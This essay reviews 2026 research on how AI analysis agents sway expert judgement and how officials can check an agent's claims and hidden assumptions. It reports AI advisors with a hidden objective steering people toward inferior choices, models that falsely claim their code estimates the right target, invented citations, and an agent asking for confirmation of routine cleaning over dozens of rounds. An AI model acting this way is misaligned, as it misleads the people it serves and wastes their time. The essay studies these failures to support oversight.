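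Every participant in the randomised part had an agent with a preference. The trial can therefore compare the effects of opposite preferences, but it can't show what the same people would have chosen alone. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. But these 11 had chosen to work without AI, and Mediafax notes that they had less experience on average. Some of the gap could come from that, though it would be surprising if all of it did. An agency that took away its analysts' agents in response to the trial might well get worse reports.

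Both options were defensible, so going along with the agent was never a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues set out to study choices of this kind, which research on overreliance usually leaves out. Their 86 percent figure measures the agent's influence and can't be used to estimate how often experts would accept bad advice.

### Is being persuaded a loss of authority?

One could conclude from these results that the analysts lost nothing. TecnoAndroid points out that following convincing and methodologically sound reasoning does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. People often take good advice from colleagues. The agent argued honestly, and the analysts were free to refuse, as they did in 14 percent of cases. An analyst with no view about weighting gains something by hearing a good reason to weight by production. If they repeat that reason later, it may simply be because they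 understood it and agreed.

The contrary answer is that if the coin had landed the other way, most of these analysts would have defended the other option, presumably with as much conviction. People often remember which arguments persuaded them and conclude that reason drives their beliefs. *Yours Is Not A World of Reason*, an Overcoming Bias post about human intellectual life, argues that this follows only if the arguments that reach them have been "greatly selected for being better than other available arguments". In the trial, chance selected the arguments, so an analyst heard a strong case for one side and may never have heard an equally strong case for the other.

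Nor can a good track record justify deferring here, because taking the system's side between two defensible options brings no gain in accuracy.

The second answer is better where the final say is concerned. An analyst who has heard the case for yield per hectare, but no comparable case for yield per unit of cost, can explain why the first measure is reasonable but not why they preferred it. A person can be open to argument and still have authority, provided they have considered the alternative seriously enough that they could have chosen it.

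But the analysts were less gullible than the coin makes them look. They didn't know about it, and they had some reason to think the agent's recommendation reflected common practice or something in the data. Outside the trial, that may sometimes be true, and the recommendation is then modest evidence in its own right. The trial also can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along, as the paper acknowledges, and both groups would count towards the 86 percent.

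### When many teams use the same model

Analysts who work without AI also have preferences they have never examined, perhaps picked up from a supervisor or a favourite textbook. These preferences vary between analysts, so a disagreement between teams can reveal that a result depends on a debatable choice. Teams that use the same AI model may lose that warning.

Suppose five teams each choose between two defensible measures, and that without AI each would be equally likely to pick either. The formula gives about a 6 percent chance that all five agree. If they all use a model that favours the first measure as strongly as the agents in the trial did, each team picks it with probability 0.86, and the chance that all five agree rises to about 47 percent. A reader would take five matching reports as strong confirmation, although the agreement came largely from the model's bias. Real models favour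 one option less strongly, and separate runs of the same model can differ, so the effect should usually be smaller.

According to IT之家, the researchers extend their warning about this kind of false consensus to AI safety research. Agents already run experiments and analyse results in that field, and human researchers are supposed to provide an independent check. In a passage that The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* translates into Russian, the researchers add that such preferences may be arbitrary or conflict with people's interests, and could shape policy even though nobody chose them.

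### When the suggestion is wrong

Other experiments from 2026 tested bad advice. In one, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September, Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate their options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Two kinds of advisor had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisors multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 87 percent of participants called one of these two kinds helpful and 79 percent the other, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral advisor. Whether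 an advisor seemed helpful was therefore almost useless for detecting bad advice. The participants were not specialists in these decisions, but the official is not a specialist in programme evaluation either.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Many could also consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. The 40-point difference between those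 two conditions can be compared with the 72 points in the Anthropic trial. It means that about 40 percent of answers followed the assistant's, whether right or wrong. Unlike the analysts, these participants could have discovered the assistant's errors by working through the puzzles. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

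A person can reject a suggestion without having a better answer by saying that they don't know. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, with Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, studied this option in five experiments released in July 2026. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI suggestions they saw were deliberately wrong. According to TecnoAndroid, just seeing a suggestion sharply reduced how many people said "I don't know". Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

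Accuracy fell partly because the study was designed so that anyone who followed a suggestion would be wrong. Following suggestions from a system that is usually right would raise accuracy. The loss of "I don't know" answers is more worrying for human review, because "I don't know" is often the correct answer when nobody has the relevant facts. The labour agency's official would probably have given that answer if asked, before seeing the report, what the leavers would have earned had they stayed. A report that omits the leavers without saying so and gives a precise figure makes that answer much less likely.

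### Planning and execution

In the coding sessions that Anthropic examined, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions, which seems at first to leave people in charge. This division can be sensible for software, because a customer who wants a working booking page may not care how the code sorts the dates.

Decisions about how to carry out an analysis can change its answer. The labour agency's official made the main planning decision by asking whether training had raised earnings. Dropping the leavers would look like a detail of execution, but it turned a loss into a gain. Three of the four choices in the farm trial (the comparison, the farms covered and the weighting) could also look like details of execution.

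The trial also casts some doubt on the planning side of the count. Session records can show that a person stated a decision, but the person may have got the preference from the agent minutes earlier. If a Greenfields analyst typed an instruction to use yield per hectare after the agent had argued for it, the record would still show a human decision.

Expertise helps in these sessions, partly because, as Anthropic found, people who know the subject recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. In the trial, however, experience did not reliably protect people against the agent's preferences. These findings are compatible because experts can often recognise an error from its results, such as a programme that crashes or a farm with a negative harvest, while a defensible choice produces no such sign. An expert therefore has to look for the alternative, or have the agent ask for their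 view before giving its own.

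## Checking the information an AI supplies

A false fact usually conflicts with a record that somebody can look up, whereas a defensible method gives no sign that another method would have led to a different conclusion. The labour agency's official can compare a pay figure with the pay file, and a citation with the paper it names. The official first splits the report into single claims and marks the ones its conclusion depends on. For each of those, the official checks that the source exists and supports the claim, then looks for contrary evidence that the report left out.

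### From a report to a list of claims

Suppose the report states that participants earned $21,000 a year against $20,000 for similar people who did not enrol, and that this gain is in line with two earlier evaluations. The official can look up the two averages and the two earlier findings separately. The claim that the groups were similar is an assumption and needs different treatment.

At that density, a twelve-page report could easily contain 300 claims. Most of them hardly matter. To find the ones that do, the official can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if a claim were false. It would if the agent got the number of training sites wrong, but not if it got either average wrong. The earlier evaluations don't enter the calculation, but they help make $1,000 believable to a reader, so they belong on the list too. Suppose the official ends up with six such claims.

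Tracing a claim means checking it against the original record, because an agent's working copy may already contain the mistake. An official who checks the $21,000 average against the original files, instead of the agent's cleaned data, will find that it leaves out the 400 leavers, even without suspecting the agent's assumptions.

### Claims from memory

Some claims have no source because the model produced them from memory. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models respond when they cannot recall an answer. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its test has 3,000 open-answer questions in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had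 the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

These figures cover only the cases where a system failed to give the right answer. In those cases, Carbon gave a wrong answer 11 percent of the time, and otherwise declined or answered in part. The share of all Carbon's answers that are false is a different figure.

The number of false answers a user sees also depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly. The firm publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 70 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it got about 59 percent right and under 5 percent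 wrong. Someone who has to rely on a model's memory might therefore do better with Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its lower accuracy.

The test covers knowledge stored in the model itself (Artificial Analysis, 2025). An agent that can search the web has less need to guess, so the rates don't predict how many errors a sourced report contains. But the rates are a good reason to distrust claims without a source. The official can tell the agent to label anything it supplies from memory, and can refuse to base the conclusion on such a claim until somebody finds a source for it.

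### Invented sources

An AI system can also cite a paper that does not exist, with plausible authors and a plausible journal. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten AI systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, had cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links did not open. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never stored a copy. By that measure, 3 to 13 percent of all links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of those links may have led to real pages that later disappeared.

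Software can do much of this checking. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing links, the three larger models reduced their dead links to under 1 percent. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged. The tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the larger models' links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, so a person still has to open those.

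The official should compare an academic reference's authors, title and year with the publisher's record, because searching for the title alone can miss errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education research, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but the wrong authors. The people listed were all prominent in the field, which would have made the reference look more credible.

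Expert readers often miss invented references. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, each of which three to five reviewers had assessed. Those papers were about 1.1 percent of the ones scanned, but the invented citations were a far smaller share of all the citations in the scanned papers, since a paper usually has dozens.

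Nonexistent references in published papers have quickly become more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. Among the computing-education conferences in *Testing Our Foundations*, SIGCSE TS had the most cases. Verified fabricated references in its proceedings rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

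The NeurIPS board responded that "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". Stevance, in *Computers can help us to do science*, calls this a "who cares" attitude. The board has a point, because an invented reference behind a background remark leaves an experiment's result standing. But it also shows that nobody opened that source before publication, and the same may be true of its neighbours. If the official finds one invented reference, the sensible response is to check every other citation in the report. (Courts have been less relaxed than the board, and have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases.)

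### Real sources that don't support the claim

Far more citations fail when the cited page is checked against the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write web-based research reports, then had an AI grader compare each claim with the page cited for it. For each of the 11 commercial models, which dated from late 2025 and early 2026, at least 94 percent of the links opened and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model.

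That last figure counts pairs of a claim and a citation. A pair failed if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so a failed claim may still be true. The software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the citation may not have belonged to. The real rate of misattribution is therefore probably lower than the scores indicate, but an official would still need to check unless it were very much lower.

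A long list of references does not show that an AI's report is well supported. Onweller and colleagues found that letting two models search more made their citations worse. As the limit on search tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as the pages accumulate.

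A misattributed claim can be hard to spot even with the source open. Suppose the agent's report says that the National Supported Work programme raised men's earnings by $1,794 and cites Imbens and Xu. The paper is real and contains that number, but the number applies only to men whose 1974 earnings are known. The full group gained about half as much. Searching the page for "1,794" would appear to confirm the claim. The official has to read enough surrounding text to learn which people, period and outcome the number describes.

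### Evidence the report left out

A citation can pass both of those checks and still mislead, because other sources may disagree with it. For example, the agent could accurately quote the small gain for one group of young men in the later official report on the JTPA experiment, but omit the large loss for the same group in the earlier report. A reader could not tell from the later estimate alone how much it had changed.

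The official therefore has to search beyond the report's references. It helps to start with the cited paper's limitations and any later corrections, then look for a review of the whole literature. The official can also ask a second agent, which hasn't seen the report, for the best evidence that training lowers earnings, and then check those sources in the same way. No search can prove that nothing is missing, but a short, deliberate search that finds no contrary evidence gives the official a much better reason to rely on the claim than if nobody had looked.

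*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) sets out similar steps for doctors and raises an obvious objection. A doctor who reads the studies, weighs the conflicting evidence and reaches a conclusion has done the work that the AI system was supposed to save. This objection would be decisive if every claim needed this much checking, but it is much weaker if only six do.

### How well readers notice errors

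A knowledgeable person who only reads an AI's text can miss most of its false statements. Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8 percent of them, and 13 percent of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

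More experienced doctors might find more errors, but another study suggests that general training in AI isn't enough. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, physicians who saw erroneous AI recommendations were 76 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent in a control group. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, and access to standard medical references did not remove the effect. The 14-point gap measures how much the bad advice damaged the physicians' own answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15.8 percent, which is the share of errors that readers detected. Because everyone had taken the training, the trial can't show whether the gap would have been larger without it.

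GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. The remaining errors may well be harder to see, since a reader who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking.

### How many claims to check

Checking all 300 claims at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, so the official might instead pick 30 at random and trace those. Suppose all 30 are correct.

If a share q of the claims in the report is false, the chance that 30 random claims are all true is roughly

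(1 − q)³⁰.

Suppose an official checks 30 of a report's 300 claims, chosen at random, and finds none false. If a fraction q of the claims is false, the chance of this result is about (1 − q)^30, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.095. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 10 percent of the report's claims may therefore still be false. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives approximately the same limit. The exact limit for a sample of 30 from 300 is 27 false claims. If more than 27 were false, a sample with no false claims would turn up less than one time in 20. If the official had found one false claim among the 30, the limit would have been about 15 percent.

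The calculation assumes that the official recognises every false claim in the sample. If the official only reads the 30 claims, and notices errors as rarely as the junior clinicians did, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − 0.158q)³⁰, which doesn't fall to 5 percent until q reaches 0.6. A clean result would then be compatible with more than half the report being false. Tracing the sampled claims to their sources is therefore far more informative than only reading them.

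Even a careful sample gives little protection against errors in the six claims the conclusion depends on. Each has only a 10 percent chance of being in the sample, and 53 percent of samples would include none of them. A low overall error rate doesn't make those six safe either. If 5 percent of claims are false, which an error-free sample of 30 can't rule out, and errors are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of the six is false, and one may be enough to reverse the conclusion.

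So the official should check all six claims, which takes an hour at the same pace, and sample from the other 294. The sample is only for estimating how carelessly the report was prepared. Several errors among the minor claims would be a reason to send the whole report back.

### Receiving a verdict or learning to reach one

The official could also hand the checking to another AI system. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps people at the time and how much of the benefit lasts. Althea is a fact-checking system that retrieves evidence about a claim. Some of the 961 participants received its verdict with a summary of the evidence. Others explored the evidence with its guidance, for instance by choosing to look into the source or to see what professional fact-checkers had found. A third group checked claims on their own with their usual websites or tools,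 and a control group read unrelated news.

Ten days later, the researchers gave everyone who returned five new claims to judge without Althea.

| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they were using it. On new claims, both groups that had used it did no better or worse than the people who had read the news. The study therefore gives no sign that one session with an AI checker damages people's judgement or teaches them anything they can use later.

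The result for people who searched alone is more striking but less reliable. The researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 45.8 percent came back, compared with 67 to 75 percent of the others. When Churina and colleagues removed the group's top scorers to compensate, its average stayed ahead, at 63 to 67 percent, but the lead was no longer statistically significant. The people who returned had scored 75.8 percent in the first session, so they maintained their performance over the ten days but did not clearly improve. The researchers did not log which sources this group consulted, so some people may have kept looking things up at the follow-up out of habit, which would be useful but isn't the same as better judgement.

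Guided exploration might have been expected to teach more than a verdict does, but the experiment provides little evidence about guidance that withholds answers. In a sample conversation from the study, Althea gave its own interim decision and then passed on a fact-checking site's rating of the claim, so both groups were receiving answers.

For a single report, the verdict is the better choice. People with Althea's help were right about ten percentage points more often than people searching alone, and probably with less effort. But professional fact-checkers had already settled nearly all the claims in the study, and nobody has published a ruling on what the agency's trainees earned. Althea was also weak on the claims that most need a person. On a standard set of real-world claims, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.80 for refuted claims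 but 0.23 for claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. The other systems tested did worse.

Someone at the agency must therefore be able to reach a verdict unaided, if only to recognise when the automatic one is wrong, and the study offers no evidence that people learn to do this by reading verdicts. One participant, who worked in the media, wanted something different from an AI checker: "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them." For the six claims that matter, the agent could find the original files and the relevant passages, and the official could write down a judgement on each claim before seeing the agent's. For the other 294, automatic verdicts are probably enough if someone checks a sample by hand.

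## Finding and changing the AI's assumptions

The labour agency's official can check the agent's pay figures against the files, but no file records the assumption that the 400 leavers can be ignored. The agent made that assumption in a line of code that kept only people who finished the course. The official had asked whether training raised earnings but had not specified whose, which left the agent to choose whom to count.

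*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) helps in spotting such cases by defining an implicit assumption as a choice built into the code but not stated in the request, where another choice would also have satisfied the request but made the code behave differently. Dropping the leavers fits this definition, because including them would have answered the same question but turned the gain into a loss.

### How a gap becomes a commitment

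Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to find "unusually large withdrawals". A database query needs a number, so the agent searches for withdrawals above 10,000. The resulting table doesn't show that the agent took "unusually large" to mean above a fixed sum, even though a withdrawal of that size might be routine for a business account.

This example comes from *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026), which tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 236 such requests. In 153 cases the query ran without error but computed something other than what the request meant. When asked for the most demanding jobs, the agent ranked job titles by how often they appeared. It treated any negative balance as a "recurring" overdraft. To find the intersections with the highest fatality rate, it counted deaths, which ranks busy roads higher.

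The two researchers decided for themselves what each request meant, so the count depends partly on their judgement. For the withdrawals, they would have preferred a threshold of two standard deviations above the average. That is more sensible than a round number, but it is still an assumption, and a fraud investigator might want withdrawals that are unusual for the particular customer. The agent could look up some missing details, such as how the applicable policy defines a "reportable" transaction, but only the person asking knows what they meant by "unusual".

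### Asking first or stating assumptions afterwards

An agent could ask for clarification instead of making an assumption, but agents seldom do. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, using several harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). On average, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with most harnesses, and in 26.6 percent with one.

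People often leave necessary details out of their requests. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a request to a research agent after seeing its answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question, such as a period or population. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed similar details from test questions and gave both versions to three agents. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the omission. Their answers to the shortened questions met the original need less well, particularly when the scope or a technical term was missing, but their citations supported the claims about as often. Checking a report's sources can therefore fail to reveal that it answers a different question from the one the user had in mind.

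Telling a model to ask questions doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In earlier tests of data-analysis agents, reported in *IDA-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 tended to proceed without consulting the user, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the user to confirm routine data cleaning over as many as 30 rounds.

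Extra questions also become less useful. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had agents ask up to ten questions before writing a database query. On average, 4.8 questions were about real ambiguities, 2.9 were about noncritical details, and the user could not answer 1.8. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that additional questions often brought no improvement or made results worse. A model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

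An agent can instead do the work and then state what it assumed. This takes none of the user's time at the start, and Wu points out that it reports what the model actually decided, whereas a question asked in advance can only cover what might matter. However, Wen and colleagues found that answers with stated assumptions usually lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed no gaps. Agents may notice only the most serious gaps, so stating an assumption probably did not cause the greater loss, but it did not repair the answer either.

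Users also need a way to act on what they read. Some participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) disagreed with assumptions that an agent had listed. Three wanted to change what the agent did by editing its requirements and assumptions. This is the third remedy, which makes each assumption a setting that users can change.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that combines settings with questions. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time, and gives reasons for each answer. It keeps the user's answers in an editable list and writes tests to check that the code follows them. In the paper's example, Aporia asks a conference organiser whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, which reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers. A conventional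 agent might have settled the matter in the middle of a long plan that the organiser approved without noticing the decision. In a study of 14 programmers, participants' understanding of the program matched the code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent.

For the labour agency, a mixture makes sense. The agent should ask at the start whether the agency wants the effect of enrolling or of completing the course, because the head of the agency can answer without seeing any data and the answer affects all the later work. Choices that come up during the work are better presented as settings the agency can change. A list of assumptions that nobody can change is the weakest option, though still better than no list.

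### Assumptions in generated code

Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, turns the choices in a piece of code into settings. Suppose a developer asks for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. A typical model's answer is less than a dozen lines long and would pass an ordinary test of whether people can log in, but it contains at least five choices the developer never made. For example, it issues tokens that never expire, keeps the list of active sessions only in memory, and protects passwords with MD5, which is no longer secure.

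AssumptionMiner first gives a language model the request and the code. The model must list every choice in the code that the request did not require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. The system records each choice along with the model's reason for it, the choice's severity and the model's confidence that it identified the choice correctly.

The system then traces each record to the code. It searches for words from the record in the kinds of statement where such a choice would normally appear, then narrows the match to the smallest relevant block. The developer sees a list of cards beside the code, and pointing at a card highlights the lines it applies to.

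To revise an assumption, the developer edits its card or picks an alternative, such as the stronger method bcrypt in place of MD5. The model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side, and the system puts the new lines back into the program.

Wu tested this on 180 short programming tasks with 676 listed assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The best combination of open models found them with an F1 score of 0.816 when it only had to name the right category of choice, such as error handling. The score fell to 0.66 when it also had to identify the same decision as the listed assumption. On a subset that people had checked, the most accurate version of the tracing step found the right lines for 64 percent of assumptions.

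AssumptionMiner's revisions changed less than half as much code as rewriting the whole function did, but only 83 percent of them compiled, whereas the full rewrites always did. Most failures occurred because changing one choice broke code that depended on another choice. Wu did not test whether the revised programs worked as intended, or whether developers made better decisions with the tool.

The extraction errors matter more for human authority. In one case the system missed the choice to keep users' details in memory, because the line of code contained no words that signalled it. In another, it reported that tokens expired after an hour when the code set no expiry. The scores may also be too high. GPT-4o wrote the reference list of assumptions, and the two developers who checked part of it judged only the entries on it, so the system would not be marked down for missing an assumption that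 GPT-4o had also missed.

### Assumptions in open-ended questions

Answers in ordinary prose also depend on assumptions, but there is no code in which to look for them. A chatbot asked whether we should fear death may reply that fear is natural but not useful, which replaces the question with an easier one about usefulness. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows such choices as a branching set of decisions. The name comes from multiverse analysis, in which statisticians run all the reasonable versions of an analysis.

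The user might first choose whether to approach the question through conceptual analysis or lived experience, and then whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The user can also start from an answer, trace the decisions behind it and change any of them. The philosophy versions average 60 decisions and 140 answers, so the interface shows one decision at a time beside a map of its surroundings.

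Behind each option is an instruction, hidden from the user, for how the reasoning should continue. After one AI agent has generated the whole structure, an AI model runs six checks on it:

- The instruction has one clear result.
- The option describes everything that its instruction does.
- The options at each decision really differ.
- No option contradicts an earlier choice.
- No reasonable option is missing.
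- Each question follows naturally from the ones before it.

Another agent repairs whatever fails. Ye and colleagues developed these checks with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, and the checks agreed with the expert's verdict on 91 percent of new test cases. Because each field had only one expert, this shows agreement with that person's standards, which others in the field may not share.

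Fifteen students tried the system. Five wrote a philosophical essay with ChatGPT's help and then revised it after using the multiverse. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganised the essay and one added open questions. Another five specified how an AI assistant should answer a controversial request, and two of them changed or extended their ideal answer. The last five gathered material for a poem. Four of them said they had learned something about poetry from the multiverse, and none said so of ChatGPT. Everyone used the multiverse second, so some of the revisions may reflect more time to think.

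Some participants found the number of possibilities overwhelming. The student who reversed their answer had worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but ultimately found the experience very helpful. Another participant said that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident", which is a reasonable response to discovering that an answer depends on a debatable choice. The analysts in Anthropic's farm trial mostly heard a case for one option, so they had less reason to doubt their answers.

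### Predicting the wrong risk

An assumption can be hard to see even when the request looks specific. Suppose a child-welfare agency asks for a model to predict which children will be reported to its hotline again within six months. Its staff will use the predictions to decide which calls to investigate, so they need to know which children would be reported again if the agency did nothing. But the agency investigated many of the past cases and offered those families services, which may have prevented further reports. A model trained on all the records therefore predicts which children would be reported again if the agency kept making decisions as it did in the past.

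These are two different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate. Let X be what the records show about a child when the call comes in, and let Y be 1 if there is another call within six months and 0 if not. Let T be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, and let Y(0) be the outcome the child would have without an investigation. Staff need

E[Y(0) | X],

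the expected outcome without intervention for children with those characteristics. A model trained on all the records estimates

E[Y | X],

the expected recorded outcome.

The difference can be large. Suppose 30 percent of children would have another call without an investigation and 10 percent with one, and the agency investigated 51 percent of cases. If its decisions were unrelated to risk, the records would show

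0.49 × 30% + 0.51 × 10% = 19.8%.

Based on this figure, an agency that investigates whenever the risk is above 25 percent would not investigate the average child's case, even though the risk is 30 percent if the agency does nothing.

Past decisions usually do depend on risk, and this can make the problem worse. Suppose one group of children has a 50 percent risk without an investigation, and the agency investigated 90 percent of them. A second group has a 20 percent risk without an investigation, and the agency investigated 10 percent. If investigation lowers the risk to 10 percent in both groups, the recorded rates will be 14 percent for the first group and 19 percent for the second. A model trained on these records would direct investigators to the second group, even though the first is at higher risk without an investigation.

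The usual remedy is to train only on cases that the agency did not investigate, since

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

This equation relies on two assumptions. There must be some uninvestigated children of every relevant kind, and among children with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to investigate must be unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. The second assumption fails if staff left a case alone because of something reassuring they heard on the phone and never wrote down. The uninvestigated children would then be safer than the investigated ones, and the estimate would be too low.

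In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether AI models notice this problem. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, job training, and a healthcare programme that gives extra support to patients with complex needs. The job-training records came from the National Supported Work programme, with a comparison group from a household survey, while the child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. Each model received 30 identical requests at each of seven levels of guidance.

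The lowest level gave only the task and a description of the data. Three levels added a plain-language account of how the agency would use the predictions and how intervention might affect outcomes. Of these, one left the target implicit, one stated it briefly and one stated it in full. Another level gave the target in mathematical notation with the assumption needed to estimate it, another told the model to train on untreated cases, and the last combined these two. The table shows how often the code estimated the outcome without intervention. The older models were tested in August and the newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

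| Guidance | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain context, target implicit | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain context, target implicit | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

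An AI model did the scoring, and on the newer models' code it agreed with one of the researchers in 104 of 105 test cases. Results may be better for job training because economists have often published analyses of those data. Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses, and GPT-6 Astra chose it in none.

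In the child-welfare request, the models were asked to predict repeat calls, but they were also told that the predictions would inform future screening decisions and that investigated families had received services. Given those details, a careful analyst would have seen the problem or asked about it. The newer models could evidently solve it once they were given an explanation of the setting. But that explanation was a strong hint, because it included the possibility that screening protects children, and a user who knows to include that has already found the assumption.

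The scores measure whether the code used a suitable procedure, not how wrong its predictions would be. Only about 0.9 percent of the patients in the healthcare data had joined the programme, so leaving them in would barely change the average prediction, though it could still affect predictions for the kinds of patient most likely to join. The same mistake is serious in the child-welfare data, where the agency had intervened in about half the cases.

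Models often described the problem in their explanation and then ignored it in their code. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57 percent of child-welfare responses, 40 percent of healthcare responses and 14 percent of job-training responses. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response did warn that its predictions were not the risk without intervention. An official who read the explanation closely would learn that the model was unsuitable, but one who saw that it discussed the issue might assume that it had dealt with it. (Whether written reasoning reflects what produced an output is a separate matter.)

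With plain-language context, 8.1 percent of the older models' responses included a false claim that their code estimated the right target or an inaccurate description of the code, compared with 3.8 percent without guidance. A partial explanation seems to have led some models to use the right words without the right procedure. Among the newer models given context, 2 of 1,350 responses had either problem.

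Telling a model which procedure to use fixed the code but usually left the procedure's assumptions unstated. When the request said to train only on untreated cases, nearly all the code did so, but only 2.4 percent of the older models' correct responses, and 21 percent of the newer models', named any assumption the procedure needs. The person who specifies a method therefore also has to ask what must be true for it to work.

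Zhang and Coston recommend checking the code itself to see what outcome it predicts, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it produces its predictions. They have not tested whether this advice improves practice.

### A routine for reviewing assumptions

The labour agency's official can review the agent's assumptions in four steps. The first is to list them. The official writes down any assumptions that come to mind before seeing the agent's list. The official then asks the agent to list every choice it made that the request did not require, with the lines of code that implement each choice and an alternative to it.

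Next, the official ranks the assumptions by how much each could plausibly change the conclusion. A rough guess is enough at this stage. The agency's question is whether training raised earnings, so an assumption that could turn a gain into a loss goes at the top, while the rounding of pay figures can go at the bottom.

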